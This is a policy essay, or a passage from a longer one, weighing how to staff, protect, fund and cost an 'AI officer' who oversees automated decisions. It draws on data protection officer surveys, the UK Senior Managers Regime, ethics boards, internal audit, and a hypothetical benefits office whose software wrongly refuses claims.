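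The GDPR's protection is also narrower than Germany's. It bans dismissing a DPO for performing the DPO's tasks, so an employer can give a different reason. When the German company Leistritz dismissed its DPO in 2018, it said it was restructuring and would use an outside provider. German law still gave the DPO a strong case. In a country without such a law, the DPO would have had to argue that the restructuring was a pretext.

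### What the DPO survey found

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how organisations treat their data protection officers (DPOs), mostly by questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and got 17,490 replies (28%). Only 2,382 replies came from DPOs, about one in eight of the DPOs contacted. The rest came from organisations, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) cautions may have described their own compliance too favourably. The EDPB's overall figures are averages or medians of national results, so an authority with ten replies counts as much as one with 10,257.

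The results on resources are discouraging for a benefits office because public bodies did worse than private organisations. Where authorities surveyed only private organisations, an average of 91% of respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient, compared with 66% where they surveyed only public bodies. DPOs at public bodies were also about half as likely to have a budget. Public bodies may be more likely to treat the appointment as a formality, since all of them must have a DPO, while many private organisations have one only because of what they do with data.

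Some organisations broke the rules on independence. In the median country, about 14% of respondents said their DPO received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids, and the share was above 20% in eight countries. Dismissals and penalties were rare, at no more than 4.35% in any country, but that doesn't show that DPOs felt safe. Most respondents were employers, and a DPO who never objects is unlikely to be punished. An employer can also punish a DPO without dismissing them. Fewer than half of the DPOs who had a budget controlled it, and one authority warned that a DPO might hold back criticism for fear of losing money.

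DPOs often had poor access to senior managers. About 17% of respondents said that nobody expected the DPO to report to top management, and the most common answer was once or twice a year. If the AI officer could raise the wages fault only at a half-yearly meeting, 30 wrong refusals a day could add up to nearly 4,000 between meetings.

The survey's most encouraging result was that large majorities of both organisations and DPOs said the DPO's advice was followed. Among organisations, 61% said they followed their DPO's opinions "very well" and 31% chose "good". Among DPOs, the figures were 47% and 38%. These answers can't show whether a DPO changed decisions or recommended only what the director already wanted. Only 36% of respondents said the organisation always recorded its reasons when it rejected the DPO's advice. Without those records, it is hard to establish later who knew about a fault.

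Legal protection also needs someone to enforce it. Belgium's authority made eight decisions about the role of DPOs between April 2020 and August 2023, including some on independence and missing support. Norway's authority imposed a fine of 4 million kroner and closely followed the reasoning in X-FAB, according to Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all*. Under the GDPR, fines for breaking the rules on DPOs can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But authorities in some EU countries can't fine public bodies, so the director of a benefits office there would have less to lose by ignoring the DPO.

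### Giving the DPO responsibility for AI

An organisation that needs an AI officer may be tempted to give the work to its data protection officer (DPO), who already knows the regulator and has some legal protection. The European Data Protection Board noted that some DPOs had taken on new roles under the EU's digital laws, and said its guidelines on conflicts of interest should take account of this.

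Many data protection officers (DPOs) have little time for more work. In the median country, only 46% worked full-time as DPOs. Most received no more than 24 hours of training a year, which might now have to cover the AI Act as well as data protection. A DPO with a law degree may not know whether a sample of 200 claims is large enough.

The DPO might also have to judge their own work. In the median country, about a third of respondents said the DPO drafted or carried out data protection impact assessments, which are the organisation's responsibility. Combining the posts could work if the DPO reviewed AI systems and the office had other people choose them, design them and write the case for them.

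### An officer from outside

Inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture work inside slaughterhouses, where they can stop the line, and a company can't legally sell meat that hasn't passed inspection. A plant manager who disagrees can appeal to the inspector's superiors but can't overrule the inspector. An officer employed by an AI regulator could have the same power over the benefits software, and the director wouldn't control the officer's pay.

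Software is harder to inspect than a carcass, though, so the officer would depend on caseworkers to mention the wages fault. They might not tell a regulator something that could get their office into trouble. A regulator's officer would therefore need a private way for staff to report problems, as well as access to the records.

In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit before trial. Whoever was right, examiners can be independent of the bank they examine and still depend on managers who have to get along with it.

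As a compromise, five councils could employ one AI officer between them, so that no single director controlled the officer's whole salary. The GDPR already allows organisations to share a DPO, and about a third did so in the median country. But several authorities worried that external DPOs with many clients had too little time for each. The GDPR's ban on dismissal covers contractors as well as employees, but a client can let a one-year contract expire without giving a reason.

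### The Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulation does the reverse, making executives who already have power personally liable. The Senior Managers Regime has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible after the financial crisis. Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, provided it can show they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

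The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked in October 2025 how this would work for AI. David Geale of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) replied that "somebody is on the hook", according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). When the chair suggested the people responsible would mainly be the chief executive and the chief risk officer, Geale said it could also be the head of a business unit. He doubted the regime needed a new senior manager for AI, and said not understanding a system would be no defence.

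A good reason to avoid a separate post is that if a bank had a senior manager for AI, the head of lending might feel free to launch a bad credit model and let that person answer for it. But if three executives might be responsible, each can assume that another has checked the model. Understanding of the models is also limited. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told the same hearing that only 34% of respondents to a survey by the two regulators said they fully understood the complexities of the models they were using.

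Geale thought personal accountability was one reason firms were adopting AI cautiously. This is plausible, although he was describing his own organisation's rules, and banks have other reasons to be cautious. He also said the FCA had taken enforcement action against a high-cost lender that didn't adequately understand its algorithm. But he knew of no case where the FCA had told a firm that its management structures were inadequate for AI specifically.

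The committee's report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), followed in January. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee concluded that the regulators weren't doing enough and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance, including on accountability, by the end of 2026. The FCA, the Treasury and the Bank of England all rejected the charge that they were waiting to see what happened, as Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026) reports. The FCA replied that it had explained in 2024 how the regime applies to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

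In July the FCA published the Mills Review, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, on how AI could change consumer finance. The regime will stay as it is, though lawyers expect the FCA to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026). Announcing the review, FCA chair Ashley Alder called the FCA's reliance on the regime and on its own consumer protection rules "critical" to keeping pace with AI.

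The Mills Review describes five levels of autonomy, from AI that helps when asked to AI that carries out approved actions while a person monitors it (summarised in Mondaq's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, 2026). "Reasonable steps" are fairly easy to imagine at the first level, where an employee reads a draft before sending it. At the last level, an executive might have to show that the monitoring would have caught a fault in time, and nobody knows yet how much evidence would be enough.

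The FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), the regulator expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems and thinks many firms invest too little in governance. Some firms had added controls only after launch. A month later, Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that these findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. An executive at a British bank can therefore be fairly sure of being liable for its AI without knowing how to meet the FCA's expectations.

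### Would the officer just take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The difference is that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it by leaving the nearest human to take the blame.

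In 2018, for example, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to stay off whenever the software was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She deserved some blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but she wasn't responsible for disabling the emergency braking.

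An AI officer who had a duty to ensure safe use but no power to stop the software would be in a worse position than Vasquez, who could at least brake the car. When newspapers discovered the 30 wrong refusals a day, the director could blame the officer responsible for preventing them.

The usual reply is that liability gives the officer leverage. An officer who could lose their career over the benefits software has a strong reason to refuse to approve it, and the director can't easily dismiss that objection as fussy. This works only if the software can't launch without the officer's approval. Otherwise, the director can ignore the objection, and liability just gives the officer a reason to resign.

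Making the director liable and protecting the officer would make more sense. If the officer advised in writing that 15% of the software's refusals were wrong, a director who launched it anyway would struggle to claim later that they had taken reasonable steps. This would give the officer leverage without a veto. That leverage would still depend on a regulator or court being willing to act, and on the officer choosing objections carefully. Objecting to all 40 of an organisation's systems would protect the officer personally, but the director would soon stop reading the objections.

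Sometimes the named technical person does deserve blame. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT platform, and many couldn't get into their accounts. The Bank of England's regulatory arm later fined TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't adequately checked that the main supplier was ready. He was a senior executive who could have demanded more evidence, so he wasn't simply a crumple zone. An AI officer who could have delayed the benefits software but accepted the company's claim of 98.5% accuracy would deserve similar criticism.

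### Ethics boards and internal audit

A panel is harder to intimidate than one employee, and nobody can blame a single member for its decisions. The FCA's examples of good practice include a firm with an independent ethics panel that reviews proposed uses of AI before deployment. A panel like this could ask the benefits office for its test results and recommend a delay. But it might meet once a month and see only the documents managers give it, so the caseworkers' complaints about early paydays might never reach it.

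Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for use in schools. It paused the project within days amid strong criticism, and nine board members resigned. They could afford to resign because they had other jobs. An AI officer who depended on the salary might find resigning much harder, which is an argument for having outsiders alongside the officer.

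Internal auditors already have some of the independence that an AI officer would need. In a well-run company, the head of internal audit reports to a committee of directors who don't run the business, and the committee has a say in appointing and dismissing the head. Auditors can look at records across the organisation, but they don't usually run or stop its operations, because they would then be auditing their own decisions. The reasoning in X-FAB is much the same. Auditing is also slow. An audit every two years would be a poor way to discover the wages fault, though it would work well for checking whether the director had answered the AI officer's warnings.

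Most British government departments get their internal auditors from the Government Internal Audit Agency, which is part of the Treasury, so the department being audited doesn't employ them. A similar agency could supply AI officers who worked in a benefits office every day but kept their jobs even if its director wanted them gone. The director could still reject their advice unless the law also gave the officers the power to stop the software.

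## How many people would it take, and who would pay?

Having people check every output at the benefits office would cost far more than employing the AI officer. Suppose a reviewer needs six minutes to open the payslips and decide whether the software's recommendation is right. Checking 2,000 claims a day would take 200 hours, or about 33 reviewers with six productive hours each. To cover holidays and sickness, the office would need to employ about 40. If each costs £40,000 a year, including pension and taxes, the total is £1.6 million a year, or £3.20 a claim over 250 working days.

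An office that had cut its caseworkers from 100 to 40 when it bought the software would need all 40 to check every decision, leaving nobody for other work such as answering the phone. Paying for these checks might not improve its decisions either, because reviewers as accurate as the caseworkers in the earlier example would correct 40 mistakes a day and introduce 57.

### Choosing which claims to check

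The office could check fewer claims, and how it chose them would matter more than how many it checked.

| What reviewers check | Claims a day | Hours a day | Reviewers at work | Errors fixed | False overrides | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 2,000 | 200 | 33 | 40 | 57 | £1.6 million |
| A random 5% | 100 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 | £80,000 |
| Every refusal | 200 | 20 | 4 | 24 | 4 | £160,000 |
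| Appeals against refusals | 20 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Fewer than 1 | £80,000 |

The row for refusals again assumes that 60 of the day's 100 errors are refusals. The row for appeals assumes that one in ten refused claimants appeals, that each appeal takes half an hour, and that the claimant's evidence lets the reviewer correct four in five mistakes.

Random sampling helps very few claimants directly, but it has a good chance of revealing that the system is faulty. Its two reviewers see about five of the day's 100 errors and fix two. A sample of 100 would include at least one claim affected by the wages fault on nearly four days in five. Even if reviewers recognised only 40% of the affected claims they saw, they would find at least one in 95% of weeks. Once somebody identified the cause and had the software repaired, 30 people a day would stop losing their payments.

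Checking every refusal helps far more people directly, but it would miss a fault that made the software overpay people, so the office would still need the random sample. Reviewing appeals costs little because claimants select the cases, but nine in ten of the wrongly refused claimants never appeal, and they may include the people least able to cope without the money.

Eight people on the payroll could do all three kinds of checking for £320,000 a year and correct about 28 errors a day, while 40 people would correct 40. But if somebody switched the software off, the seven at work on an average day could decide only 140 of the 2,000 claims by hand. To suspend only the automated refusals, the office would need ten caseworkers free to take over. So the ability to stop the system may cost more than the checking that shows when to stop it, and whoever budgets for "human oversight" could easily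 leave it out.

### What specialists cost

Most of the figures on pay and staffing come from organisations that benefit if employers believe they need more specialists. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), for example, sells training and a certificate in AI governance. Its *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025), a survey of more than 1,600 people, gives a median salary of $151,800 for those who work only on AI governance and $169,700 for those who also work on privacy. At least 77% of respondents held an IAPP certificate, so they may not be typical of people doing this work.

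Pay also varies a lot by region. IAPP gives a base salary of $112,000 in Europe and $190,000 in North America across all the fields it surveyed. Think Digital Partners' *Public sector faces talent challenge as digital governance salaries surge* (2025) converts the worldwide median for AI governance to £119,000 and reports that government pay is lower than private-sector pay. The benefits office would probably offer less than that median, but £120,000 a year is a reasonable guess at the full cost of an experienced officer, including pension and taxes.

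IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found that organisations expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year. IAPP published the report with Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The average is a poor guide for a benefits office, because the respondents' organisations had an average of 24,565 employees. The survey also dates from spring 2024. IAPP ran another in 2025, but its *Organizational Digital Governance Report* (2025) left team sizes and budgets for later publications.

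The same survey suggests that many employers weren't planning to pay for these people. Only 8% of respondents said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals, and 64% considered the budget insufficient. Where the privacy or legal department was in charge, about two-thirds of organisations had an AI governance budget below $100,000, which wouldn't cover one median salary. Some may pay their staff from another budget, but it's hard to see how most of them could pay for ten people.

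### What governments have estimated

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight would cost a deployer roughly €5,000 to €8,000 a year. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics*, a secondary source, gives a figure of €7,764 per AI model, out of a total compliance cost of €29,277.

These sums make sense only if oversight is very light. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) valued working time at €32 an hour, a rate that some businesses told the researchers was too low. If the whole €7,764 went on staff time, it would buy about 243 hours a year, or one hour per working day. At the benefits office, an hour is enough to check ten of the day's 2,000 claims, and checking all of them would use up the year's hours on the second day.

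The study estimated the cost for an average firm and an AI system worth €170,000, and by design it didn't distinguish deployers from developers. That was a practical way to estimate a total for the whole economy. But the cost of reviewing cases depends on how many people the system affects, and a cheap system can affect a great many.

Critics of the Act use much larger numbers. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues the industry's side, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year in operating costs, including €100,000 for personnel. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the Commission's figures, replied that it had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 for a quality management system built from scratch. The developer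 is responsible for that system, so neither side's figures are much use for estimating the cost of an officer at a deployer.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2023), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, examined a bill to create a council of federal chief AI officers. It expected the council to need five full-time staff and $10 million over 2023–2028, plus $1 million for agencies' strategies and reports. It estimated the same staffing and cost for a programme to train federal managers in AI. Neither estimate includes the chief AI officers' pay. Five people in a central office could not do an officer's job, because they would have about two hours a year for each of the 3,611 federal uses of AI.

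### Who could pay

The deployer pays by default, and this is a good arrangement because it makes the deployer count the cost of oversight when deciding whether to buy the software. An office that replaces 60 caseworkers at £40,000 each saves £2.4 million a year. Eight reviewers and an officer would cost £440,000, less than a fifth of that. If the software isn't worth buying once this cost is included, it only seemed cheap because claimants bore the losses from its mistakes. The drawback is that the director can cut the oversight budget in a bad year and see the savings immediately.

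The developer could often prevent the same harm for much less. If ten benefits offices bought the software and each had two people sampling claims, they would together spend £800,000 a year looking for faults that the developer might find with a few weeks of testing. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For many faults that is the developer, and Htin argues that developers act negligently if they leave customers to supervise a system nobody can understand. An office could require in its contract that the developer pay for independent tests and for every wrong refusal above an agreed rate. But it shouldn't let the developer employ the officer, because the officer would then be judging their own employer's product.

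A levy would separate the officer's pay from both. Britain's financial firms already fund the FCA through fees. If 2,000 organisations with high-risk systems paid an average of £5,000 each, the £10 million raised would pay for about 83 officers at £120,000 each. Each officer would cover about 24 organisations and could spend about nine days a year at each, long enough to check test results and read the complaints but not to monitor a system daily. The fee should rise with the number of people affected, so that the benefits office pays more than a recruitment firm that screens 40 applicants a month. For public bodies, a levy mostly moves taxpayers' money from one account to another, but the director could no longer cut the officer's budget.

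General taxation could pay for a central team instead. This makes most sense for work that every office would otherwise repeat, such as testing a common product or warning other offices about a fault. The local office would still have to employ the reviewers, because they need to be close to the payslips and the people who understand them.

### An officer in every firm?

About 1.4 million British businesses have employees. If a fifth of them used AI, clause 4 of Lord Holmes's bill would have required 280,000 officers, not counting the self-employed. If each officer spent an hour a week on the role, at £30 an hour, the cost would be about £1,500 a year per firm and £420 million a year in total. The weakness of treating the officer as "a role" is that the three-person lettings agency would pay £1,500 a year to supervise a chatbot that drafts emails, while the same hour a week would be useless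 at the benefits office.

Requiring officers only in large businesses would limit how many are needed. Britain has roughly 8,000 businesses with at least 250 employees, and a full-time officer in each would cost about £960 million. But the number of employees is a bad measure of risk. A builder with 3,000 workers might use AI only to summarise meetings, while a software company with 20 might use it to rank job applicants for 1,000 employers.

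A threshold based on risk fits the problem better, though organisations would be tempted to label their systems low-risk to avoid it, as US agencies can by deciding that a system isn't high-impact. Counting decisions would leave less room for argument. The law could require an officer wherever AI influences more than 10,000 decisions a year about someone's income, job, housing or health. The benefits office would pass that number in a week, but the lettings agency never would. A small clinic whose AI helps with 500 cancer diagnoses a year would also be exempt, so the rule would need a lower threshold for the most serious decisions.

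Below the threshold, or in a small public body, someone could do the job part-time. Australian federal agencies can do this with the CAIO post. Social Cyber's *AI “Accountable Officials” In the APS* (2025), an editorial about the Australian Public Service, warns that an executive's other duties may compete with their AI work. The data protection officer's team may not have time to spare either. ISACA, an association that sells certificates, reported in January 2026 that the median privacy team in its survey had shrunk from eight people to five, and that half of respondents expected their budget to fall.

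Small bodies would probably do better to share an officer. Five councils that employed one between them would pay £24,000 each and get about 44 days a year. Each council would also need somebody to notice problems on the other days. IAPP's profession report describes a version of this arrangement at TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, where executives appoint "data stewards" in each part of the business, who get special training and help their colleagues assess AI systems. A council could give this role to an experienced caseworker for half a day a week, provided it reduced their caseload to match.

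### Are there enough trained people?

In the 2024 Lords debate, Baroness Kidron said the world would need "hundreds of thousands of AI professionals", according to Hansard. She was repeating a claim by the chief executive of IAPP, who had also told her that Britain was well placed to produce them. She gave no calculation, and IAPP would sell certificates to many of these people. The number isn't absurd, since 280,000 part-time officers in Britain alone would reach it, as would 10,000 offices worldwide with 40 reviewers each. But those are different jobs, and neither estimate shows that the world needs hundreds of thousands of senior specialists.

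In a survey by the recruiter Barclay Simpson (2026), 56% of those who employ privacy and AI governance staff said shortages were affecting performance, and 95% said it was challenging to find skilled people in the privacy market. Recruiters have an interest in reporting shortages, although one would also expect shortages in a new field.

In 2023, IAPP found that 33% of respondents complained of a lack of training and certification, and 31% of a lack of qualified people. In its 2024 survey, complaints about training and certification fell to 13%, while complaints about a lack of qualified people stayed at 31%. These results only hint that people were gaining qualifications faster than employers were finding the skills they wanted, because the questions may not have been identical.

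The exam for IAPP's AI Governance Professional certificate is multiple choice and covers how AI works, the relevant laws, and how to govern the development and use of a system. ISACA offers a certificate in AI auditing for qualified auditors. Both cover useful knowledge for an officer, but a candidate can choose the right definition of automation bias in an exam and still approve a refusal based on two wage payments in one month. IAPP advertises that holders of its certificate earn 26% more than people with no certification. Even if the certificate caused the difference, which IAPP doesn't claim to have proved, higher pay wouldn't show that holders catch more errors.

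Other professions test this directly. Specialists who read mammograms for the NHS breast screening programme regularly examine sets of difficult cases with known answers, in a scheme called PERFORMS, and can compare their results with their colleagues'. The benefits office could give each reviewer a smaller version of its test before launch, with 200 closed claims, 50 of which had wrong recommendations. It should score both the errors reviewers corrected and the correct recommendations they overrode, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. Htin proposes that deployers should train operators on how the system fails as well as how it works, and that a hospital that skipped this training should be liable.

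The reviewers and the officer would therefore need different training. The reviewers already know the benefit rules and could learn the software's weaknesses in a few days of practice on real cases. The officer needs statistics, some law and the experience to question a supplier. These take years to acquire, so the office would have to hire someone who already had most of them.

### Is it worth the money?

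The government told Lord Holmes that a duty to appoint officers could become a disproportionate burden. Negligence law has a way to test that kind of objection. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a fault like the one with the wages, and complaints would expose it after three months. By then it would have affected about 1,860 people. Random sampling would probably find it within a week, after it had affected 150 people, so 1,710 would be spared. If each wrong refusal costs £500 in late fees, borrowing and staff time, sampling would prevent £855,000 of harm when the fault occurs, or an average of £171,000 a year. That is more than twice the £80,000 cost of the two samplers.

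It doesn't justify a full-time officer as well, since the three of them would cost £200,000. An officer who looked after two or three such systems, or who was shared with other offices, would be worth the money. The result also depends heavily on the £500 average, which would be too low if a tenth of the 1,710 people lost their homes.

The cost objection is right about full review. Compared with the next cheapest option, checking every refusal, checking every output would cost another £1.44 million a year. It would fix 16 more errors a day but add 53 false overrides a day. The extra review would do net harm unless an average correction prevented more than three times the damage caused by a false override, and corrections would have to prevent even more damage to justify the £1.44 million.

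Htin, who uses Hand's formula to analyse human oversight, thinks that AI makes B hard to define. If a hospital buys a system because it detects patterns in scans that doctors can't see, no amount of effort will let a doctor check them, and B approaches infinity. B is easier to define for the benefits office, because a caseworker can read a payslip. P is also difficult, because the 20% above is a guess and a different guess could change the answer. Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, which would let courts and insurers estimate the risk. An insurer could then charge the office less if the office sampled its claims, but the discount would reflect only losses the office would have to pay for.

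That limit matters because the office pays B and its claimants suffer most of L. Liability is supposed to make the office pay for that loss, but British courts rarely let people sue a public authority for negligence over a benefits decision. A director who looks only at the office's budget could therefore conclude that the samplers aren't worth £80,000, even though they prevent twice that much harm.

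The case for officers may depend mostly on rare disasters. The A$721 million that Australia promised in Robodebt refunds would have paid for about 2,900 officers for a year at A$250,000 each. The refunds returned money the government should never have taken, so they don't measure the damage, which also included years of distress. Still, if 290 agencies had each employed an officer for ten years and one of those officers had stopped Robodebt, many people would consider the money well spent.
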